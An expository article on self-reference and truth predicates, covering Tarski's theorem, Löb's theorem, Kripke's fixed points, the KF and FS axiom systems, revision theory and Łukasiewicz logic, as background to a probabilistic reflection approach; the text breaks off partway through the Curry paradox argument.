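# Probabilistic truth predicates and reflection principles that avoid Tarski's undefinability theorem

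## Self-reference, the liar and Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem, published in 1933, shows roughly that no consistent language rich enough for elementary arithmetic can contain a predicate "is true" that works correctly for all of that language's own sentences. Most attempts to get round the theorem change the logic or restrict what the predicate has to do. A more recent one replaces truth with probability, so that the language has a symbol for "the probability of φ" instead of "φ is true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain its own probability function, provided the function is allowed slight uncertainty about its own exact values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that hosted the work, announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft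 of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

### Sentences as numbers

A formal language has a fixed set of symbols and exact rules for which strings of symbols are sentences. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and equality, plus variables and logical signs such as ¬ ("not"), → ("if … then") and ↔ ("if and only if").

A theory is a set of sentences that contains everything one can deduce from it. People usually specify a theory by listing axioms. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual axiomatic theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A model is a collection of objects together with an interpretation of the symbols that makes every sentence either true or false. The standard model of arithmetic is the natural numbers, with the symbols given their usual meanings.

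Provability and truth are different properties. A sentence is provable in PA if it can be deduced from the axioms in finitely many steps. It is true in the standard model if it holds for the natural numbers, whether or not PA proves it. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true in the standard model, and consistent if it proves no contradiction. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are unsound.

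Kurt Gödel found a way to discuss sentences inside arithmetic by giving each one a number. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out his scheme, in which each symbol gets a number and the code of a string is the product of the successive primes 2, 3, 5, …, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 5, the string "0=0" has the code 2¹ · 3⁵ · 5¹ = 2430. Deductions are finite sequences of sentences, so they get codes in the same way.

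Facts about strings then become facts about numbers. For example, a number codes a variable in this scheme exactly when it has the form 2^(12+2y), which is an arithmetical property. The relation "n codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code m" is far more complicated, but a machine could check it, and arithmetic has a formula for every relation that a machine can check. Putting "there is an n such that" in front of its formula gives a formula Prov(x), which is true in the standard model of exactly the codes of sentences provable in PA. ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for φ's code, so Prov(⌜φ⌝) is the arithmetical sentence that expresses "φ is provable in PA".

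### The diagonal lemma

Coding makes self-reference possible. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula F(x) there is a sentence G such that a theory with enough arithmetic proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

So whatever property F expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself.

The trick is easier to see in English. Take the phrase "yields an English sentence when put after its own quotation", and do to it what it describes:

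"Yields an English sentence when put after its own quotation" yields an English sentence when put after its own quotation.

The sentence above is about the result of applying an operation to a phrase, and that result is the sentence itself. It contains neither the words "this sentence" nor a name for itself.

In arithmetic, the numeral for a formula's code names the formula, as quotation marks do in English. Let sub be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x) and returns the code of B(⌜B⌝), the sentence obtained by replacing x with the numeral for the formula's own code. Because sub is computable, a theory with enough arithmetic has a formula Sub(x, y) that represents it: for each number n, the theory proves that sub(n) is the unique y for which Sub(n, y) holds. The proof of the lemma then takes four steps.

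1. Given F, let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that Sub(x, y) and F(y)".
2. Let G be the sentence B(⌜B⌝).
3. By the choice of B, the theory proves that G holds if and only if F holds of the value of sub at B's code.
4. That value is the code of G, because G is what one gets by putting B's code into B. So the theory proves G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

For example, let F(x) be "x is even". The lemma gives the sentence "there is a y such that Sub(⌜B⌝, y) and y is even", which is equivalent to the claim that its own code is even. In Gödel's scheme the first symbol of any string contributes a power of 2, so every code is even. The sentence is therefore true and provable in PA, and its self-reference causes no contradiction.

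Gödel took F to be "x is not provable". The resulting sentence is true if and only if it is unprovable. If PA is sound, it cannot prove this sentence, because the sentence would then be false. The sentence is therefore unprovable, and so it is true. This is the first incompleteness theorem in its simplest form, and it involves no contradiction. Saul Kripke concluded from Gödel's work that one cannot simply ban self-reference, and in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) he called self-referential sentences "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself".

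### From the liar to Tarski's theorem

A contradiction does arise when F is "x is not true". The informal version is the liar paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. If the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true.

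Calling the liar sentence neither true nor false resolves the paradox for "This sentence is false". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out, this does not work for "This sentence is not true", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is still not true.

To turn the paradox into a theorem Tarski needed an exact statement of what a truth predicate must do. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave the example that "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. An adequate definition of truth has to imply every equivalence of this form, one for each sentence of the language. This demand is the T-schema: for every sentence φ,

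True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

Now suppose that a theory contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, and that it proves the T-schema for some formula True(x).

1. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬True(x). This gives a liar sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).
2. The T-schema holds for every sentence, so it holds for L, and the theory proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
3. Putting the two together, the theory proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

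The last line is a contradiction, so the theory is inconsistent. The argument works whether True(x) is an arithmetical formula or a new symbol with its own axioms, because the diagonal lemma also applies to formulas containing the new symbol. If the theory is the set of all sentences true in the standard model, the argument shows that no arithmetical formula defines the set of codes of true sentences, although one does define the set of codes of sentences provable in PA.

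The argument rests on four assumptions, and every way round the theorem gives up or weakens at least one of them.

- Classical logic. The third line is fatal only if no sentence can be equivalent to its own negation. In a logic with degrees of truth, a sentence that is exactly half true has a negation that is also exactly half true.
- Enough arithmetic to represent the function sub. A theory too weak for this need not contain a liar sentence, but it is also too weak to reason about its own sentences in any useful way.
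- The full T-schema, for every sentence and in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the directions "capture" (from φ to "φ is true") and "release" (from "φ is true" back to φ), and some theories keep more of one than of the other.
- One predicate for all sentences, including those in which the predicate itself occurs. Such a predicate is type-free.

Christiano and his co-authors keep classical logic, arithmetic and a single type-free symbol, but replace the T-schema with a condition on probabilities that is not quite exact.

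### Tarski's hierarchy and Kripke's complaint

Tarski gave up the type-free predicate. He briefly considered changing the logic but rejected the idea, and concluded that nobody should use a language that contains both names for its own sentences and a truth predicate for them. He instead used two languages, an object language and a metalanguage. The object language is the one under discussion. It has no truth predicate for its own sentences, so the liar sentence cannot be formed in it. The metalanguage contains the object language, has names for its sentences, and is what Tarski called "essentially richer". In the metalanguage one can explicitly define truth for the object language by first specifying which objects satisfy the simplest formulas and then working up to complex ones. All the equivalences of the T-schema follow, but only for sentences of the object language.

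Discussing truth in the metalanguage requires a further metalanguage, and so on. The result is a sequence of languages L₀, L₁, L₂, …, in which each language after L₀ has a truth predicate for the one before it. The sentence "It is true that it is true that 2+2=4" must then contain two different predicates, true₂ for the outer "true" and true₁ for the inner one.

Kripke objected that English has just one word "true", and that speakers do not attach subscripts to it and often could not. In his Watergate example, John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, while Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each man means to include the other's remark. In Tarski's scheme, Dean's "false" must then be at a higher level than Nixon's statement, and Nixon's "false" at a higher level than Dean's statement, which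 is impossible. Yet it is often easy to work out who is right. If Dean has said one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false, and if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's claim is true.

Defining "true" as "true at some level" does not restore a single usable truth predicate. That predicate would apply across Tarski's whole hierarchy, so a new liar sentence would follow.

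Tarski thought everyday language too loosely structured for the question of its consistency to have an exact meaning, and he saw no scientific need for a language that contains its own truth predicate. This seems fair for physics or geometry. It is less satisfying for a system meant to reason about its own conclusions, because at whatever level of Tarski's hierarchy the system works, it has no truth predicate for its statements at that level. Kripke later built a language with a single truth predicate in which liar sentences get no truth value.

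### Provability, Löb's theorem and nonstandard numbers

Provability, unlike truth, can be defined in arithmetic, but two theorems show that it is a poor substitute.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with a mechanically checkable list of axioms, and at least the strength of PA, cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, proved by Martin Löb in 1955, is more general. It states that if such a theory proves "if A is provable, then A", then it already proves A. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove the implication for every sentence A, even though the implication only means that A is true if the theory proves it.

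A later chapter of the same textbook, *The Unprovability of Consistency*, presents the proof as a relative of a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". If S is provable, then so is "if S is provable, then A". The theory can verify its own proofs, so "S is provable" is also provable, and hence so is A. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then A is provable". If it also proves "if A is provable, then A", then it proves "if S is provable, then A", which is equivalent to S. The theory therefore proves S, so it also proves that S is provable, and A follows.

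The second incompleteness theorem follows when A is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the theory is consistent.

Someone who trusts PA can add its consistency as a new axiom. The stronger theory still cannot prove its own consistency, and adding that as another axiom produces a theory with the same limitation. This limitation is also an obstacle to designing an agent that should rely on its own future proofs.

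If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the opposite axiom, that PA is inconsistent, yields another consistent theory. This theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. It also proves, by direct calculation, that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on for every ordinary number. Gödel called a theory ω-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves of each number 0, 1, 2, … that it has the property and also proves that some number lacks it.

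Every consistent theory has a model, so the enlarged theory has one. This model must contain an element that serves as the bogus proof, and that element is larger than all the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A model of arithmetic with such extra elements is called nonstandard.

True theories also have nonstandard models. The University of Colorado lecture slides *Applications of Compactness* construct one in which every true sentence of arithmetic still holds. Add a new name c to the language, along with the infinitely many axioms "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 1+1", and so on. Any finite number of these axioms hold in the ordinary numbers if c names a big enough one. The compactness theorem states that if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, so does the whole set. The true sentences and the new axioms therefore have a model together, and in it c names something greater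 than every ordinary number. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, using a richer language, such as that of set theory, does not get rid of these models.

PA has nonstandard models as well as the standard one, which is not a defect. An ω-inconsistent theory, however, has only nonstandard models, so it cannot be true of the ordinary numbers, and this is a serious defect in a theory meant to describe them.

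### Three meanings of "reflection principle"

The literature on truth and self-trust uses the phrase "reflection principle" for demands that are easy to confuse.

In mathematical logic, "reflection" means soundness reflection, the principle that whatever a theory proves is true. Its formal version is the schema Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, which Löb's theorem restricts. Logicians often add the schema for one theory as an axiom of a stronger theory, which is harmless if the original theory was sound.

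In epistemology, "reflection" usually means a rule that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for degrees of belief. As Briggs puts it in *Distorted Reflection*, a person's present credence in a proposition should equal the credence they expect to have later. If someone thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave them 90% or 30% confident of rain at the weekend, they should be 60% confident today. Briggs notes that the rule is intuitively plausible but faces many apparent counterexamples.

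In the draft by Christiano and his co-authors, "reflection principle" means a condition on a single probability function P, whose language contains a symbol for P itself. The condition requires P to describe its own values correctly. For example, if the probability of φ lies between 0.6 and 0.7, then P should give probability 1 to the sentence stating that it does. The condition does not involve proof or changes of belief over time. It is the counterpart for probabilities of the T-schema, so it must deal with the sentences that the diagonal lemma constructs using P.

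## Truth predicates that apply to their own sentences

Tarski's theorem rules out a type-free truth predicate that satisfies the whole T-schema in classical logic. A type-free predicate is still possible if it leaves some sentences unsettled or satisfies only part of the schema. Logicians have built both kinds, and the best known is Kripke's, published in 1975.

### Kripke's construction

Kripke asks the reader to imagine someone learning the word "true". A teacher explains that one may call a sentence true exactly when one may assert it, and deny that it is true exactly when one may deny the sentence. At first this helps only with sentences that do not contain "true". A learner who accepts "snow is white" will call that sentence true. If the learner knows that a newspaper printed it, they can conclude that the newspaper printed something true, and then call that conclusion true too.

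The formal version starts with a language whose predicates all have definite meanings and adds a new predicate, True(x). Its interpretation consists of two disjoint sets, an extension and an anti-extension. True(x) is true of everything in the extension, false of everything in the anti-extension, and undefined for everything else.

Compound sentences can now have undefined parts, and Kripke mainly uses the strong Kleene rules to evaluate them. Negation swaps true and false and leaves an undefined sentence undefined. The rules for "and" and "or" are as follows, and the order of φ and ψ doesn't matter.

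| φ | ψ | φ and ψ | φ or ψ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | undefined | undefined | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| undefined | false | false | undefined |
| false | false | false | false |

"For every x" works like a long "and", "there is an x" like a long "or", and "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". Kripke held that an undefined sentence fails to make a statement rather than having a third truth value, and that ordinary classical mathematics is enough to describe the construction.

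The two sets grow in stages.

1. At stage 0 both are empty, so True(x) is undefined for everything.
2. At each following stage, the extension consists of the sentences that were true at the stage before. The anti-extension consists of the sentences that were false, plus everything that is not a sentence.
3. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, where each set collects everything it contained at any earlier stage. Stages ω+1, ω+2 and so on follow, one for each ordinal. (The ordinals are numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond the finite ones.)

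Some ordinary generalisations become true only at the infinite stages. Take the list "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", "'"snow is white" is true' is true", and so on. Each sentence on it becomes true at some finite stage, but "every sentence on the list is true" becomes true only at stage ω.

The construction depends on the monotonicity of the Kleene rules, which means that putting a sentence for which True(x) was undefined into one of the two sets never changes or removes a truth value that a sentence already has. The table shows that whenever an undefined part gives a definite result, as in "true or undefined", the result would be the same if that part were true or false. Stage 0 is empty, so stage 1 includes everything in it. By monotonicity, stage 2 then includes everything in stage 1, and so on, so a sentence that gets a truth value keeps it at all later stages.

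The process must eventually reach a stage that settles no new sentences, because the sentences form a set and there are more ordinals than members of any set. At that stage, the extension of True(x) consists of exactly the true sentences of the language, including those that contain True(x). Kripke calls such an interpretation a fixed point. For arithmetic, the process reaches a fixed point at the first ordinal that no computer program can represent as an ordering of the natural numbers.

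This is the least fixed point, because every other fixed point includes it. Any fixed point includes stage 0. If a fixed point includes one stage, it also includes the next, because the operation that produces the next stage is monotone and leaves the fixed point unchanged. It therefore includes every stage.

### Four sentences, and the definition of groundedness

Besides the liar, the standard test case is the truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself true.

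| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Least fixed point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Snow is white" | true | true | true | true |
| "'Snow is white' is true" | undefined | true | true | true |
| The liar | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| The truth-teller | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The liar sentence L is equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝). At stage 0, True(⌜L⌝) is undefined, so its negation is undefined too, and L enters neither set. True(⌜L⌝) is therefore still undefined at stage 1, and likewise at every later stage. The truth-teller stays undefined for the same reason.

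Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The liar and the truth-teller are both ungrounded, but only the liar is paradoxical. If one puts the truth-teller into the extension at stage 0, it is true at every stage, and the process leads to a fixed point in which it is true. Another fixed point makes it false. If one puts the liar into the extension, it comes out false, so no fixed point can have the liar in its extension.

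These definitions refer to what holds in all fixed points or in some, much as "necessary" and "possible" refer to possible worlds. *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Walsh 2024) makes the comparison exact with a modal language whose operators refer to fixed points. Groundedness and paradoxicality are definable in this language, but Walsh proved that Kripke's notion of an intrinsic truth value is not. A sentence has an intrinsic truth value if it has that value in some fixed point that conflicts with no other fixed point.

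Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on the facts. Suppose Jones's only remark about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Normally one would check this remark by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose one of them is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and the rest are evenly split between true and false. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false. The paradox can't be detected from the remark's wording, and Kripke concluded that no test of form or meaning could filter out the paradoxical sentences in advance.

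The least fixed point also contains the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy. Tarski's lowest truth predicate can be defined as "is true and does not contain the word 'true'", and the higher ones can be defined in turn. Speakers no longer need to choose a level, because the level of each grounded sentence depends on the stage at which it gets a truth value.

At a fixed point, φ and True(⌜φ⌝) have the same status, so one can infer either from the other. This is weaker than the T-schema, because if φ is undefined, so is True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the limitations of the approach, noting that in strong Kleene logic even "if φ then φ" can fail to be true. Hartry Field has developed a more complicated theory with a better conditional.

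### What Kripke's language cannot express

The liar sentence L is not true in the least fixed point, because no stage of the construction puts it in the extension of the truth predicate. Only the metalanguage can express this fact. In the object language, the sentence for it would be ¬True(⌜L⌝), which is equivalent to L and therefore undefined. Kripke acknowledged this limitation and wrote of "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy".

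Saying that the liar is neither true nor false does not help, because under the Kleene rules, with φ and True(⌜φ⌝) interchangeable, this is equivalent to saying that it is both true and false.

Adding a predicate for "undefined" would break monotonicity, so the proof that a fixed point exists would no longer work. For example, the predicate would be true of "'Snow is white' is true" at stage 0 and false of it at stage 1. The predicate would also allow a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is false or undefined, which is a new liar sentence. Philosophers call this pattern "revenge". In *Truth and the Liar Paradox* (2011), the mathematician Nik Weaver gives an example aimed at Kripke, a sentence to the effect that it is not true at any stage of the construction. One can prove this sentence in a language rich enough to describe the stages, but the construction never makes it true.

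The gaps also affect general laws. Under the Kleene rules, "no sentence is true together with its negation" is undefined because it covers the liar sentence L. "Every theorem of classical logic is true" is also undefined, because "L or not L" is such a theorem.

Kripke's defenders reply that a truth predicate does not have to express everything about its own semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGee, Terence Parsons and Soames have in effect argued that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact that the truth predicate does not have to express. Kripke similarly suggested that words like "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong to a later stage of language, in which philosophers reflect on how "true" works, and that his model describes the language people speak before that. This is a good defence of the construction as an account of everyday English, but a weaker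 one if the language is supposed to describe its own semantics.

Field instead adds an operator "determinately" to express that the liar sentence is not determinately true. With this operator, one can also form a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not determinately true", and describing its status requires a stronger operator. Field's theory has infinitely many such operators.

Kripke also considered "closing off" the predicate, making True(x) false of everything outside its extension. The language becomes classical, and ¬True(⌜L⌝) becomes true. But L is equivalent to that sentence, so L is now true while True(⌜L⌝) is false. The predicate still applies only to sentences that were true before the closing off, so one needs a new predicate for those that are true afterwards.

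Van Fraassen's supervaluations handle the gaps differently and preserve some of the general laws. They count a sentence as true if it is classically true on every way of completing True(x) into a fully defined predicate. This rule is also monotone, so the same argument gives a least fixed point. Every theorem of classical logic is true in it, and so is the general statement "all theorems of classical logic are true". However, "L or not L" is true in it although neither L nor its negation is.

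### Axioms for truth: KF and FS

Kripke's construction uses set theory to interpret the truth predicate from outside the language. The alternative is to add True(x) to Peano arithmetic as a primitive symbol, keep classical logic, and state axioms for it.

McGee showed in 1992 that consistency alone does not determine which instances of the T-schema to adopt, because there are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of instances. Moreover, for any arithmetical sentence A that PA cannot decide, there is an instance that is consistent with PA and proves A, even if A is false. This is because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to "C is true if and only if A", which makes the instance of the T-schema for C equivalent to A.

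The main theories therefore use general laws about how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. Two attractive laws are that ¬A is true if and only if A is not true, and that True(⌜A⌝) is true if and only if A is. The two laws are inconsistent. The liar sentence L is true if and only if ¬True(⌜L⌝) is true. By the first law, this holds if and only if True(⌜L⌝) is not true, and by the second, if and only if L is not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) distinguishes the two best-known systems by which of these laws each one keeps.

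The Kripke-Feferman theory, KF, drops the law for negation. Solomon Feferman devised it to axiomatise Kripke's fixed points under the Kleene rules. It extends PA with induction for formulas that contain True(x) and with the following axioms.

- An atomic sentence of arithmetic is true if and only if it is correct, and its negation is true if and only if it is incorrect.
- True(⌜A⌝) is true if and only if A is true, and ¬True(⌜A⌝) is true if and only if ¬A is true.
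- ¬¬A is true if and only if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if both parts are, and its negation is true if and only if ¬A or ¬B is true.
- "A or B" is true if and only if at least one part is, and its negation is true if and only if ¬A and ¬B are both true.
- "For every x, A(x)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n, and its negation is true if and only if ¬A(n) is true for some n. The axioms for "there is an x" mirror these.

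Substituting L for A in the second item shows that L is true if and only if ¬L is true, so either both are true or neither is. Kripke's construction rules out both being true, and many versions of KF add an axiom that does the same. With that axiom, KF proves every instance of release, the direction from "φ is true" to φ. It also proves that L is not true, which is equivalent to L. KF therefore proves L, and so proves that capture, the direction from φ to "φ is true", fails for L.

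KF thus proves a sentence and also proves that the sentence is not true. It uses classical logic, while the sentences it proves true obey Kleene's logic. For instance, it proves "L or not L" and also proves that this disjunction is not true. Someone who accepts KF therefore cannot consistently add that everything KF proves is true, which is a drawback for a theory of truth. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten removed the mismatch with a system called PKF, which uses Kleene's logic throughout. PKF is much weaker than KF, even in the theorems it proves about ordinary arithmetic.

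Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard made the opposite choice in the Friedman-Sheard theory (FS), which they introduced in 1987. FS also adds axioms to PA, but they are simpler.

- An atomic sentence of arithmetic is true if and only if it is correct.
- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if both parts are, and "A or B" is true if and only if at least one part is.
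- "For every x, A(x)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n, and "there is an x such that A(x)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for some n.

FS keeps both directions of the T-schema, but only as rules for theorems. If φ is a theorem, one may infer True(⌜φ⌝), and if True(⌜φ⌝) is a theorem, one may infer φ. Neither rule applies to assumptions, so one cannot suppose that the liar sentence L is true and then use the second rule to infer L. FS proves that either L or ¬L is true, but it cannot prove which. If it proved L, the first rule would give True(⌜L⌝), which contradicts L. If it proved ¬L, which is equivalent to True(⌜L⌝), the second rule would give L, again a contradiction.

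In FS, the provable sentences and the provably true ones are the same. The drawback is that FS is ω-inconsistent, as McGee's 1985 work implies, although its theorems about ordinary arithmetic are all correct. FS is also weaker than KF because it reproduces only the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy, while KF also reproduces infinite levels up to the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

### The revision theory

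The revision theory of truth also keeps "true" two-valued, but does not give every sentence a settled value. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger proposed it independently in the early 1980s, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap wrote the standard account in 1993. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, the theory aims to describe how people reason about paradoxical sentences, without trying to block that reasoning.

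One begins with any guess about which sentences are true, for example that none are. One then takes this guess as the extension of True(x) and uses classical logic to work out which sentences hold. Those sentences form the next guess.

| Sentence | First guess | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Snow is white" | not true | true | true | true | true |
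| "'Snow is white' is true" | not true | not true | true | true | true |
| The liar | not true | true | not true | true | not true |
| The truth-teller | not true | not true | not true | not true | not true |

The liar sentence alternates between true and false forever, while the truth-teller keeps whatever value the first guess gave it. The revisions continue through the infinite ordinals. At a limit stage such as ω, a sentence whose value has settled keeps it, and Gupta and Belnap allow either value for a sentence that has not settled. A sentence is categorically true if it eventually stays true whatever the first guess and whatever the choices at limit stages.

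Repeatedly revising a first guess about which sentences are true gives better results in some cases than Kripke's construction with the Kleene rules. Let A be "B is true or C is true", B be "A is true", and C be "A is not true". Informally, A is either true or not true, so either B or C is true, and therefore A is true. After three revisions, every first guess leads to that answer, with A and B true and C not true. Under the Kleene rules, all three are undefined in the least fixed point.

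One can read the Friedman–Sheard theory (FS) as an axiomatisation of the revision process through its finite stages. The revision theory also faces revenge paradoxes. Weaver's example is a sentence stating that it is itself always false and never true, which does not seem able to alternate between true and false as the liar does.

Philosophers have applied both approaches to probability. *How to express self-referential probability* extends Kripke's construction and gives some sentences a range of probabilities rather than a single one. An abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Revision Theory of Truth'* describes probabilities that track how often a sentence is true during revision.

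### Weaver's restriction to meaningful sentences

In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) proposes keeping the T-schema for a type-free truth predicate, but only for meaningful sentences. Weaver argues that Tarski demanded too much in requiring the schema to hold for every sentence. Once sentences can refer to their own truth, some well-formed sentences may have no clear meaning, and if φ is meaningless, then so is "φ is true if and only if φ".

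For the same reason one cannot simply write "if φ is meaningful, then φ is true if and only if φ". With a meaningless φ inside it, the whole conditional would be meaningless. Weaver therefore uses a further predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if we can be rationally compelled to affirm it. The T-schema becomes

Meaningful(⌜φ⌝) → Assertible(⌜True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ⌝).

In *A Formal System for Reasoning about Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) builds a small system called ATM on this principle. It also has the axioms that everything assertible is meaningful, that if φ is not meaningful, then it is assertible that φ is not true, and that if φ is meaningful, then it is assertible that φ implies its own assertibility. The converse inference, from "φ is assertible" to φ, is allowed only when "φ is assertible" is a theorem, as in FS.

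The logic is intuitionistic, so "φ or not φ" is not a general law and refuting "not φ" does not establish φ. Weaver's reason is that nobody can survey truth as a completed whole. For any truth predicate that covers a definite collection of sentences, one can form a true sentence outside the collection and then extend the predicate to cover it.

In ATM, if the liar sentence L is meaningful, then it is assertible that L is true if and only if L. Since L is equivalent to "L is not true", a contradiction is then assertible. If L is not meaningful, then it is assertible that L is not true, which makes L assertible and therefore meaningful. ATM thus proves that L is not meaningless. In classical logic it would follow that L is meaningful, which would yield a contradiction by the first argument. This does not follow in intuitionistic logic, and Weaver proves that ATM is consistent.

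The drawback is a theorem stating that it is not the case that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Weaver takes this to mean that we cannot rule out a compelling proof of a falsehood, which he thinks is right, because a guarantee that no such proof exists would be circular. ATM is also very limited. It has no quantifiers or arithmetic, and its sentences concern only one another's assertibility, truth and meaningfulness, although Weaver reports a consistency proof, in a book, for a broader set of axioms. ATM keeps the T-schema, but one can apply it to a sentence only after establishing that the sentence is meaningful.

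### Too many undefined sentences

Christiano and his co-authors found it unsatisfying to leave some sentences without a truth value. In the excerpt from their 2013 draft that MIRI published, they object that languages with such gaps have no predicate for "undefined" and that nothing limits how many sentences end up undefined. Their main concern is that many properties that matter to anyone interested in self-reference become undefined, not just contrived examples like the liar.

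The objection is strongest against Kripke's construction with the Kleene rules, where even "every theorem of classical logic is true" has no truth value. Supervaluations give that sentence a truth value, and FS has no gaps, so the objection does not count against every type-free theory. But none of these theories offers a status between true and false that the language itself can describe. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013) proposes using probability for this. It argues that people already treat most meaningful assertions as more or less probable, so little would be lost if some sentences had probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

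## Degrees of truth: the full T-schema in Łukasiewicz logic

In Kripke's construction, the T-schema fails for the liar because a conditional between two undefined sentences is itself undefined. Decades earlier, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had designed a three-valued logic for statements about the future, which he thought were neither true nor false until events settled them. In his logic, "if φ then ψ" is true when both parts are indeterminate. Smith (2010), in *Curry’s paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, finds little to motivate this rule except that it keeps "if φ then φ" true. But the rule also makes True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L true even when the liar sentence L is indeterminate, as the T-schema requires.

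Three truth values are too few, so theories of truth use the continuum-valued version of the logic, in which a truth value can be any real number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true).

### The rules for the connectives

Let φ have the value x and ψ the value y.

| Sentence | Value |
| --- | --- |
| not φ | 1 − x |
| if φ then ψ | min(1, 1 − x + y) |
| φ and ψ | min(x, y) |
| φ or ψ | max(x, y) |
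| φ if and only if ψ | min(1 − x + y, 1 − y + x) |
| for every n, φ(n) | the infimum of the values of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … |
| there is an n such that φ(n) | the supremum of those values |

The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below, and the supremum is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If every value is 0 or 1, all these rules agree with classical logic.

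A conditional φ → ψ is completely true when ψ is at least as true as φ. Otherwise, its value is 1 minus the difference between their values. A biconditional is completely true exactly when both sides have the same value, so the T-schema requires that True(⌜φ⌝) and φ always have the same value.

The essay *Infinitesimally False*, co-written by Abram Demski, suggests vague statements such as "that box is small" as a natural case of partial truth. But degrees of truth are not probabilities. If φ has the value 1/2, then "φ and not φ" and "φ or not φ" also have the value 1/2, whereas their probabilities are always 0 and 1.

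### Paradoxes as equations

With these rules, a self-referential sentence becomes an equation for its own value x.

| The sentence is equivalent to | Equation | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This sentence is not true" | x = 1 − x | 1/2 |
| "This sentence is true" | x = x | any value |
| "If this sentence is true, then it is not true" | x = min(1, 2 − 2x) | 2/3 |
| "If this sentence is true, then φ", where φ has the value r | x = min(1, 1 − x + r) | (1 + r)/2 |

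In the third row, x can't be 1/2 or less, because the right-hand side would then be 1. Above 1/2 the equation is x = 2 − 2x, which gives x = 2/3. The last row is a Curry sentence, named after the logician Haskell Curry. If φ is completely false, the Curry sentence has value 1/2, the same as the liar.

The third row also shows why three values are not enough, since 2/3 is not among 0, 1/2 and 1. The same problem arises with any larger finite number of values. A logic with the n + 1 values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 has no value for a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then if this sentence is true, then … 0 = 1", with n copies of the condition. The sentence's value x must satisfy x = min(1, n(1 − x)), and the only solution is n/(n + 1), which is not a multiple of 1/n. With n = 1 this is the liar in classical logic, and with n = 2 it is the sentence in the third row. Bacon (2011), in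 *Curry’s paradox and ω-inconsistency*, traces this family of sentences to a 1954 paper by Moh Shaw-Kwei.

### Curry's paradox and the loss of contraction

Some classical inference must be given up, and Curry's paradox shows which one. Let C be a sentence equivalent to "if C is true, then φ", where φ is any sentence, such as 0 = 1. Classical logic with the T-schema then allows the following argument.

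1. C implies "if C is true, then φ". By the T-schema, this gives C → (C → φ).
2. Assuming C twice is no different from assuming it once, so C → φ.
3. C → φ is equivalent to C, so C holds.
4. From C and C → φ, it follows that φ.

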